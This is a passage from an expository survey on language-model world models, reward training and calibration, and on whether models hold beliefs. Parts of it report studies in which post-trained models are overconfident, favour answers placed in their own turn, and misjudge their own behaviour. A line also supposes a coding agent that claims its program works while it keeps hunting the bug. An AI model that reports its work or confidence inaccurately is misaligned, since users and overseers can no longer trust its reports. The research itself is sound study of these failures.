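The last column comes from a test in which the researchers replaced one turn in ten, on average, with another legal one, so the network had to find a new route to the destination. They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. The reconstructed map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the network's map.

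This is good evidence that the two networks trained on efficient routes lack a usable map, but not that they predict their training data badly. After a random detour, the route is usually no longer a shortest path, so it falls outside the training distribution, and even a perfect predictor of shortest paths could fail there.

The random-walk network is a harder case. It separated different states almost perfectly and still produced possible routes 74% of the time when three in four turns were detours. Its compression score was 100% when the test compared only single next turns, but 50% with full continuations. The full test is severe because it samples up to 30 continuations and fails the network if any token in them has a probability above 1% after one sequence and below 1% after the other, even if the two are almost equal. I think the scores are more likely to mean that the network tracks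 the state fairly well, with some traces of the route taken, than that it has no map at all.

The training data has the same effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues retested two of Li and colleagues' networks, which had both done well on legal moves and on probes. The one trained on artificial games scored 98% on compression, and 97% of its games remained legal with random detours on 10% of moves. The one trained on championship games scored 0%, and only 5% of its games remained legal. Strong players never make most legal moves, so the training loss barely distinguishes terrible moves from illegal ones.

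Balogh and Jelasity's adversaries search for the worst cases. The strongest plays white and picks the legal move that leads the network to give the most probability to a single illegal reply. On ordinary games, the networks with the largest training sets produced legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Even at 99.75%, about 16% of games with 70 replies would contain an illegal one. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 17% when white played the moves the network rated most probable.

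In games that began with openings from its training data, the network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, and the adversary succeeded about 39% of the time. When games began with 20, 40 or 60 random moves instead, the adversary's success rate rose to 67%, 79% and 86%.

The adversary refutes the claim that the network always obeys the rules, but it can't refute the claim that the network usually tracks the board, since a person playing without seeing the board also gets lost in strange positions. The rise in errors after random openings is more informative, because the rules of chess are the same there and a network that applied them to an accurate board would have less reason to get worse.

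### Whether predicting several tokens helps

If the trouble comes from predicting only one token ahead, training a network to predict several at once might help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the shortest-path taxi routes.

| Tokens predicted at once | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Possible routes with 1% detours |
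|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 21.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 19.5% | 70.8% |
| 8 | 11.4% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

The gains are about the size of the measurement error, and distinction got slightly worse. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that predicting further ahead makes the internal representations of sequences that share a future more similar. This helps when the sequences have reached the same state, but it also makes different states harder to tell apart when they lead to the same place. The researchers trained a small linear model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E, and found that predicting two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D, which is in neither route.

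Their remedy adds a penalty that keeps each prediction of a later token close to the internal state the network reaches after reading the true tokens in between. With eight tokens, this raised compression to 14.3% and success with detours to 73.3%, still far from a correct map. The theory gives little reason to expect more, because a perfect next-token predictor already implies the right probabilities for any number of tokens, by the chain rule. Training on more tokens at once can therefore change only what a network learns easily.

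### Transfer to new tasks

A world model should also help with questions the network wasn't trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests this with planetary orbits. A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted them well, but it failed to apply Newton's law when adapted to other physics tasks, such as predicting the forces on the planets. Predicting orbits well doesn't require that law, since Kepler described them accurately decades before Newton explained them. The failure is therefore evidence that the network doesn't represent forces, but it could still represent the planets' positions and velocities.

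In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) test whether networks infer the consequences of a general rule. One of their artificial worlds has 1,024 states and two actions, "left" and "right", that always undo each other. If going left from state 2 leads to state 1, then going right from state 1 must lead to state 2. They trained networks on two-step paths and withheld 5% of the transitions, choosing ones that could be inferred from the rule and the remaining transitions.

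When the training sequences showed the intermediate state of each path, the networks learned every transition they saw but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training didn't help. When the same paths were used but the intermediate state was hidden from the input, accuracy on withheld transitions averaged 96% for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order makes no difference, and actions equivalent to two others in a row. The result held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. Neither method worked when the rule was that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

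Accuracy also fell quickly when a transition followed only indirectly from the training data. In a world where the order of actions makes no difference, a transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the withheld transitions right when they followed directly from what it had seen. It got 49% right when they depended on one other withheld transition, and 15% when they required a further step. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

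Detkov and Thomson found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned base language models on facts about 512 renamed people. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" got about 1% of withheld facts right. Models trained on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out Ines, got 45% right for pairs such as successor and predecessor and 73% right for grandparents. Some of the 73% comes from a shortcut, since these sentences nearly state that Vera is Dana's grandparent. In the artificial version of this task, removing such hints lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%. Neither phrasing taught the models to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines".

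Training on both phrasings used ordinary next-token prediction, so the objective alone can't explain the difference. What a network learns also depends on what the text leaves out, and ordinary prose leaves out a great deal. But these tests concern facts stored in the weights, and a network that fails them could still combine the same facts if they appeared in its context. The chess and taxi studies test whether a network can keep track of a situation in its context.

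*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) provides the best evidence that transformers can learn a complete set of rules. STRIPS is a formal language for planning problems that lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. The researchers trained transformers on action sequences in five settings, such as stacking blocks and carrying cars by ferry. They then used each trained network to determine which facts held after each step, and worked out the conditions and effects of every action from the results. A standard planning program used these rules to solve 98% to 100% of new problems.

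The training differed from ordinary next-token prediction and gave the networks far more help than a language model gets. Every action was labelled possible or impossible, half of the actions on average were impossible, and special tokens described the facts at the start and end of a sequence. But the study is still relevant to the failures of the chess and taxi networks. On test sequences up to four times as long as those in training (up to twice as long in one of the five settings), the standard transformers judged every action correctly in only 24% to 58% of these sequences, depending on the setting and on how they encoded the order of tokens. Yet the rules extracted from the same networks on short sequences were nearly always good enough to plan with. A variant of attention that favours the most recent relevant action got 96% or more of the long sequences right. So a network that has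 learned the rules can still fail badly on unfamiliar sequences because it can't keep applying them over a longer context.

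## What changes when outputs count as actions

The next-token objective scores a network on text that people wrote. When a language model answers a question or operates a program, its own tokens fill much of the context, and they can affect what happens next. These tokens are then actions as well as predictions, and a network that predicts experts perfectly may still act badly and misjudge the results.

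### When a guess becomes evidence

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door A or door B. An expert who knows where it is writes down the letter of the right door, then opens that door and records what is there. A network trains on many such records, which never mention how the expert knew. Ideally, the network assigns probability 1/2 to each letter. After an expert has written "A", it should assign probability 1 to the next line reporting a prize.

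When the network writes the letter itself, it samples "A" at even odds, so the letter doesn't depend on where the prize is. But the context looks exactly like one that an expert began, so the network again predicts a prize with probability 1, even though the door is empty half the time.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this problem with two boxes instead of doors and call the mistake a self-delusion. They argue that a predictor should treat only what comes from outside as evidence, and treat its own output as an *intervention*, written do(A). If an expert wrote the letter, Bayes' rule gives

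$$P(\text{prize at A}\mid \text{A})=\frac{\frac12\times 1}{\frac12\times 1+\frac12\times 0}=1.$$

If the network wrote it, "A" was equally likely wherever the prize was, so

$$P(\text{prize at A}\mid do(\text{A}))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12.$$

With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the two answers would be 0.9 and 0.5.

Which treatment is right depends on what caused what, and the probabilities of the records don't settle that. If someone placed the prize behind whichever door the writer named, the letter would determine the prize's location no matter who wrote it. Fiction works the same way, since a novelist puts the prize behind door A by writing that it is there.

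A network that writes "A" and then "prize" has also produced a typical record of an expert at work. This is what we would expect if generating a document amounts to picking a writer and letting that writer finish it. The mistake matters when the next line has to report what is behind a real door, or when a reader relies on the record.

Repeated choices can make the problem worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays 75% of the time and the other four pay 25% of the time. An expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. A network that imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best starts by picking one at random. The table gives the probability that this arm is the best.

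| Stage | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After the arm fails to pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Under the first treatment, an arm that has just failed looks better to the predictor than it did before being tried. In one simulated run, this predictor chose the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm produced a reward only five times. It settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, while the predictor that treated its choices as interventions found the best arm in all three.

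In conversation, the user's words are evidence about what the user knows and wants, but an ordinary next-token predictor also treats its own words as evidence about their writer. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who name a paper's author have often seen the paper, so the guess makes further claims about Maxwell more probable. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the context reveals most of what the writer knew, and large when the context is ambiguous.

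Language-model agents show behaviour of this kind. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models repeat a tool call that has just failed, and traces this to the wording of the failed call in the context, not to the error message. The slot-machine calculation predicts this repetition, but so does a simple tendency to copy. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added a sentence to an agent's unfinished reasoning asserting that its second choice of action was correct. The agent's preferences moved towards that action, mainly because of what the sentence asserted, and the effect was smaller late in the reasoning. An unsupported assertion can therefore influence an agent when it appears in the agent's own reasoning.

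### Training on the network's own actions

One remedy, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, is to keep the expert available during training. The network writes its letter, and the expert then reveals which letter she would have written. The loss depends on the probability the network gave to the expert's letter, but the network's own letter stays in the context. Over many rounds, the network's letter matches the prize door only half the time, so the network learns not to treat its own letter as a clue.

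Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. If the record has "A" and the network writes "B", the record doesn't show what would have followed "B". Switching to another record that begins with "B" doesn't help, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that one. More records of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

Douglas and colleagues tested the effect of training a network on the outcomes of its own actions, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and five had a new one each time, which only the experts knew. A small transformer trained on the experts' games gave its own attempts far too high a probability of success. Further training on its own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced the divergence between its predictions and the true outcomes from 1.386 to 0.177.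 Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, because training could not reveal the five random settings.

"Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models" also describes a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose a player makes three choices between a diamond and a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, 1/8 play three diamonds and win, and 1/4 start with a heart and win. A predictor of winners' moves therefore gives a first diamond a probability of only 1/3. After a first diamond, it always predicts another diamond, so it would win every game it began that way. It chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the rest, even though it will choose them itself.

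Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. It now wins every game that it starts with a diamond and half of those that it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure converges to an optimal strategy in finite games like this one if the initial policy gives every action some probability. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds raised a transformer's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, with a draw counting as half a win. These are toy games, but the method resembles current practice with language models. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), for example, an agent tries alternatives to an expert's action, uses the results to explain why the expert's action was better, and trains on those explanations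 with the ordinary next-token loss.

### The optimum under a reward

In most reward training, the model generates outputs, a program or a second network scores each one, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score rather than to match what an expert would have written. The scoring network usually learns from human comparisons of answers, while a program can check mathematics or code directly.

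If the reward were all that mattered, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for diverging from the model they started with. Write π₀(*x*) for that model's probability of output *x*, π(*x*) for the new probability and *r*(*x*) for the reward. The objective is to maximise

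$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats, and β sets its price. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β ln *Z* + β ln(π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)). Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

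$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, which multiplies each old probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the factors are e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.389. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these factors gives 0.9 and 0.739, and dividing by their sum, 1.639, gives new probabilities of 0.549 and 0.451. The objective is then 0.247, compared with 0.100 for leaving the model unchanged and −0.151 for always choosing the rewarded answer, where the penalty outweighs the reward.

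| β | Unrewarded answer | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 0.451 |
| 0.25 | 0.142 | 0.858 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

Real training only approximates this optimum. It uses sampled outputs, so it can't reinforce a good answer that is never sampled. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes a Qwen3 model that had too few tokens to finish its reasoning on mathematics problems. For 99.2% of the problems, every sampled answer earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Turning off the long reasoning and allowing more tokens reduced that share to 60%.

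### The Bayesian reading and its limits

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(*r*/β) as the likelihood, and *Z* rescaling the result. In the example, the reward changes the probabilities exactly as evidence 7.389 times as likely under the second answer would. Korbak and colleagues describe the "evidence" as the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward.

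Fan extends this reading to other methods. Each one first sets a target distribution and then fits the network to it. For prompting with examples, the target is the posterior predictive distribution given those examples. For fine-tuning on good answers, it is the distribution the answers came from, and for reward training it is π\*.

The equivalence holds better for the targets than for the training procedures. Reward training minimises *D*(π‖π\*), while fine-tuning on samples from π\* minimises *D*(π\*‖π). If a network can represent π\* exactly, both objectives have the same optimum. If it can't, the optima can differ, because the first divergence mainly penalises giving probability to outputs that π\* makes unlikely, and the second mainly penalises neglecting outputs that π\* makes likely. In Fan's tests, two reward-training algorithms changed the weights in almost the same direction when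 their samples stayed close to the starting model, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. Reward-weighted fine-tuning changed them in a very different direction, with a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Fan therefore limits the claimed equivalence to the targets and the general form of the updates.

The reading also doesn't make the result a belief. In Bayes' rule, a likelihood is the probability that some source would produce the evidence, and a person can be wrong about it. The designers choose the factor exp(*r*/β), which is why Fan calls it a "pseudo-likelihood". For a reward of 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the factor from 7.4 to 54.6 without any new evidence. Rewarding politeness makes the trained model more likely to write a polite reply, but polite replies haven't become more common in existing documents, and nothing else in the world need have changed.

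The formula describes real conditioning in one special case. Suppose a judge approves each output with some probability, and the reward is β times the logarithm of that probability. Then exp(*r*/β) is the probability of approval, and π\* is the distribution of the starting model's outputs given that the judge approved them, though approved outputs may still be false.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often give about the same result as stopping training at the same divergence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of the divergence during training.

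### What happens to calibration

The same formula shows how reward training can spoil calibration. Suppose a model gives answer X a probability of 0.6 and answer Y 0.4, and each is right exactly that often. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives X a probability of

$$\frac{0.6\,e^{6}}{0.6\,e^{6}+0.4\,e^{4}}\approx 0.917,$$

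although X is still right only 60% of the time. The training has worked as intended, since choosing X more often earns more reward. Its output probability now reflects a choice as well as uncertainty.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect of post-training on six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They compared the probabilities of the answer letters on multiple-choice exam questions with how often those answers were right. The averages over the six models are:

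| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training caused most of the increase in error, and the chat format added a little. The increase varied greatly between models. With the chat format included, the error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma.

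When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. This suggests that post-training may do more than turn letter probabilities into choices. Part of the reason may be that rewards for correctness ignore confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a reward is the same whether the model answers with 51% or 99% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

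Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found what they call an ownership bias. They showed each post-trained model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn improved calibration without retraining. The bias resembles the mistake with the two doors. Most assistant answers in post-training data are good, so a network could learn to treat being in the assistant's turn as evidence that an answer is right, even when the researchers put it there.

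Other work also suggests that reward training in particular makes models overconfident. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reward training raised accuracy more than fine-tuning on correct answers did, but left models overconfident, while the fine-tuned models were much better calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers made overconfidence in mathematics worse, but the models it tested already had calibration errors above 0.3 before this training. Good calibration on exam questions evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks.

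Developers can repair some of the damage by scoring the model's stated confidence as well as its answers. If an answer is right 60% of the time, the quadratic penalty averages 0.24 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.39 for 0.99, so subtracting it from the reward favours stating the accurate confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead added a supervised calibration step before reward training. That step alone cut the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14 on tasks like those in training and from 0.47 to 0.25 on other tasks. On the unfamiliar tasks, though, the model's confidence became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

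### Personas and self-recognition

For a base model, a persona is one of many writers who might have produced the context. Under the formula for π\*, reward training multiplies each persona's weight by the average of exp(*r*/β) over its outputs, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If helpful personas have a total weight of 1% and always earn a reward of 1, while all others earn 0, then β = 0.2 multiplies the helpful personas' weight by 148 before rescaling and brings it to 60%. A modest reward can therefore make a rare persona the usual one. Reward training also changes how each persona writes, unless all of that persona's outputs earn the same reward.

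G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, argue that post-training also changes how a network responds to its own text. They had Llama 3.1 70B read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of its next-token predictions. The post-trained version was most certain when reading its own answers, especially when they appeared in the assistant's turn. The base version showed almost no difference. Each of five post-trained models had its lowest entropy on its own text. The effect persisted when the researchers told the models to write as a pirate or a scientist, but entropy was lowest for the default assistant.

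Post-trained models also settled on a subject early. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, they chose the same food far more often than base models did. When the researchers began the answer with a different food, the entropy of the rest of the answer went up. G. and Lindsey interpret these results as a shift from simulating a character to "enaction", in which the network treats the character's words as its own actions.

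The evidence that models recognise their own text is better than the evidence that they treat it as their own actions. Entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text overall, but in the comparison between models at the largest size, the difference was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. It was absent in models with about 2 billion weights. In OLMo-3, it first appeared after fine-tuning on fixed example answers that the model hadn't generated, so it doesn't require learning from the consequences of actions. G. and Lindsey suggest a simpler possible explanation. Even base models become more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens, and a model's own text is rarely surprising to it. Recognising its own words also wouldn't make a model discount them as evidence, and the ownership bias gives them more weight.

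It also doesn't give a model much knowledge of its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how they would act in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to a user's pushback. The correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was only 0.04. Showing them the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to be describing assistants in general rather than themselves.

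### Feedback through later training data

Even without post-training, a network's outputs can affect what later networks learn, because people publish them and developers collect new training text from the internet. Some writers see this as a weak form of action and describe it in terms of active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, an organism reduces its prediction errors both by improving its model of the world and by acting to make the world fit its predictions. Pretraining improves a network's model, and on the active-inference view, its published outputs could also make the world fit its predictions.

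Suppose a model finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. People copy the explanation into papers and blogs, the next model trains on them, and training reinforces whatever computation produces that explanation. This requires no goals or intentions. The feedback loop is slow if training runs are far apart, but continuous learning or live internet access would speed it up. Proponents expect faster loops to make the world match models' predictions more closely and, more speculatively, to make models more self-aware.

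The strength of the pull depends on how people use the model. If 70% of writers use one phrase and 30% another, a model that samples in proportion leaves the shares unchanged, however much it writes. A model that always picks the more common phrase and supplies a tenth of the next corpus raises that phrase's share to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 73%. Readers can have a larger effect by publishing some outputs and discarding others. An output's share of the model-written text in the next corpus is then proportional to its old probability times its chance of publication. This is the reward-training formula with the chance of publication in place of exp(*r*/β).

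The main objection comes from G. and Lindsey's account of pretraining. The training text is fixed, so the network can't affect it and has no incentive to model the consequences of its outputs. This is right for a single training run. Proponents can reply that selection happens across runs, but the next run rewards predicting the popular explanation no matter who wrote it, so a network whose predecessors had nothing to do with the explanation benefits just as much. The loop therefore gives outputs real effects without specifically rewarding a network for having caused them. This is a much weaker kind of action than choosing an output for its effects.

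This kind of feedback may not improve the network's picture of the world either. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions. Retraining helped in the padlock game because the records included whether the lock had opened, but a web page that repeats a model's guess adds no evidence about whether the guess was right.

The prediction about self-awareness has little support so far. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) placed agents that process images and text in front of a mirror, where they could use their own movements to work out which reflected body was theirs. Stronger agents sometimes managed it, but many looked in the mirror and still failed to identify themselves. This result is only indirect evidence against the prediction, because the experiment tested feedback within a single task, whereas the active-inference view is mainly about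 feedback that changes the weights.

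## Whether norms of rationality apply to a language model

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being arational from being irrational. A toaster is *arational*, even when it is faulty, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because the norms do apply to her and she falls short of them. If language models are arational, their incoherent answers are product defects but not failures of rationality.

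Some computer scientists call any system rational if it does what it is supposed to do, so a working thermostat counts as rational. Hofweber and colleagues set aside this "deflationary" sense and focus on the one we use to judge people, which depends on internal states such as beliefs and how they fit together. In this sense, a language model can be rational or irrational only if it has beliefs or something close to them.

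### Must a belief aim at truth?

The fact that people can learn from a language model that Paris is the capital of France doesn't show that the model knows this, and so doesn't show that it believes it. People also learn facts from dictionaries and from animal tracks in the snow, and neither dictionaries nor snow know anything. Hofweber and colleagues argue that beliefs differ from other states that represent the world in their standard of correctness. Believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't is a mistake, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, while there is nothing wrong with imagining it.

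On their account, training shapes a base model's internal states to predict text, so a state is defective if it makes the predictions worse, whether or not what it represents is true. This applies even to a network with a world model. A simple, false picture of the world might predict the training text better than a complicated, true one, and it would then not be defective. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

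Further training could make truth part of the standard for a language model's internal states. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects those states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, as might pretraining on text that the developers chose for its truth. Pretraining on text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what a state is for.

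Norms of coherence follow for models with this aim, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true and so some of them must fail the standard. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues use Joyce's dominance argument, in which any incoherent set has a coherent alternative that always does better on a proper score.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that next-token training can select for states that track the world as a means of predicting words. For example, a network that has to predict a physics textbook would benefit from representing physics. They compare this with the evolution of toads, whose visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects because this response helped their ancestors catch flies. According to teleosemantic theories, which explain what a state represents by what it evolved to do, the toad's state represents such objects.

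They also check language models against four other philosophical conditions on representation: internal states should carry information about the world, affect the system's output, take part in recognisable reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent. Besides the Othello and belief-state experiments, they cite probes that recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2's activations, and a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku activated possible rhyme words before writing the line that led up to them. They consider the evidence for representation strong, but concede that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree.

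Hofweber and colleagues can accept all this, because they grant for the sake of argument that the networks represent the world and deny only that a base model's representations are beliefs. But the toad example weakens their reason for the denial. The toad's visual state exists because it helps with feeding, yet it still seems mistaken when nothing small and dark is moving. If serving a further purpose ruled out truth as a standard, truth would not be a standard for many reward-trained models either, since a false answer that the raters believe earns the same reward as a true one. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this worry about raters and leave it open.

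They could reply that whether a network has beliefs depends on what its developers intended the training to achieve. Then two networks with identical weights, trained on identical text, could differ in whether they have beliefs because only one developer chose the text for its truth. The two networks would still behave identically. This is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, who want to know whether models are rational partly to explain and predict their behaviour.

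### From saying yes to having a credence

Applying a coherence norm to a model's credences also requires a way to determine what those credences are, because credences attach to propositions and a network assigns probabilities to tokens. Hofweber and colleagues link the two with the Minimal Assent Connection, which measures how strongly a model believes a proposition by how likely it is to agree when asked.

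Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to replies to the question "Is it the case that Oslo is north of Rome?"

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.12 |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 0.03 |
| Anything else | 0.25 |

The probability of "yes" alone is too low to be the credence, because the model can agree in other words. The total for agreement, 0.60, is also too low, because a quarter of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore divide the probability of assent, as(*p*), by the combined probability of assent and dissent, ds(*p*):

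$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}=\frac{0.60}{0.60+0.15}=0.80.$$

Listing every way of agreeing is impractical, so they suggest using only "yes" and "no" as an approximation. Here that gives 0.50/0.62, or about 0.81.

The definition allows incoherent credences. Suppose that when someone asks the same model whether Oslo is *not* north of Rome, it agrees with probability 0.18 and disagrees with probability 0.42. Its credence in the negation is then 0.30, and the two credences sum to 1.10. Hofweber and colleagues allow this deliberately, since they regard the match between denying a proposition and affirming its negation as a requirement of rationality on believers, not as part of what a credence is. They also limit their account to "revealed" belief, because it would attribute the wrong beliefs to a model that lies.

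Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject a rule of the same form. Their main objection is that it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies because they want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credences, and they couldn't if the hedges helped define the credences. That explains why a measure without hedges would be useful, but not why this one would be accurate. If a model answers "probably" with probability 0.95, "yes" with 0.049 and "no" with 0.001, the formula gives it a credence of 0.98, which is close to certainty, although it nearly always says "probably".

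Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a probability of 70% for "yes" and 12% for the hedge "probably" into a single degree of confidence. They add that the probabilities change when someone rewords the question, and that there is no reason to treat "Is it the case that" as the correct wording.

Keeling and Street also doubt two other common methods of measuring a model's credences. If a researcher asks a model how confident it is, the percentage it writes is one random draw from many possible answers. Repeating a question and counting the answers avoids relying on a single draw, but the count depends on sampling settings such as temperature. They think sampling at a temperature of 1, with no tokens excluded, would avoid this distortion. Even then, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

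Reward training adds another difficulty, since it can raise the probability of an answer that is no more likely to be right than before. Under the Minimal Assent Connection, the higher probability would count as stronger belief. The connection is therefore hardest to interpret in reward-trained models, which are among the main candidates for having beliefs on Hofweber and colleagues' account.

Language models could have credences even if the methods for measuring them are faulty, and Keeling and Street think it is plausible that they do. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean it literally, since many of them want honest models and distinguish honesty from imitating a well-calibrated person. The best argument that these credences exist would be that they explain what models can do, such as describing a simulated place after exploring it through text commands.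 But sensitivity to statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities. Probes can use a network's activations to tell true sentences from false ones better than chance, but the activations might encode whether a sentence is true without encoding a degree of confidence in it. They might not even encode anything like belief, since a probe would also succeed by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

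How strongly a model's "yes" supports the claim that it believes something depends on what a belief is. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. On this view, saying "yes" is only part of the evidence. If a coding agent says that its program works but keeps looking for the bug, we have reason to doubt that it believes what it said. Representationalists hold that a belief requires an internal state with the right role in producing behaviour, and an answer alone doesn't show that the model has one. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still open whether language models have beliefs and desires.

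### Training small models to be coherent

Betz and Richardson claim in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* that suitably trained language models can be epistemic agents, meaning agents that hold coherent degrees of belief and revise them rationally when new evidence arrives. They tested the claim on 60 small T5 transformers, which learned to fill gaps in texts and to complete them.

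The texts described the order of 200 objects in an artificial language, where "a R b" means that a comes before b, and "a S b" means that a comes after b. For each network, 15 simulated authors wrote 100,000 texts in total. Each author ordered the objects consistently, but the authors agreed on only part of the ordering. Betz and Richardson hid the middle letter of "a R b" and took the network's probability for R as its credence that a comes before b.

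After this training, the credences were often incoherent, although every text was consistent. The networks did badly on two tests based on the laws of probability. One was a form of the multiplication rule, and the other required that the order of earlier sentences make no difference. Some networks also violated more than 15% of the transitivity constraints, which link the credence that a comes before b and the credence that b comes before c to the credence that a comes before c.

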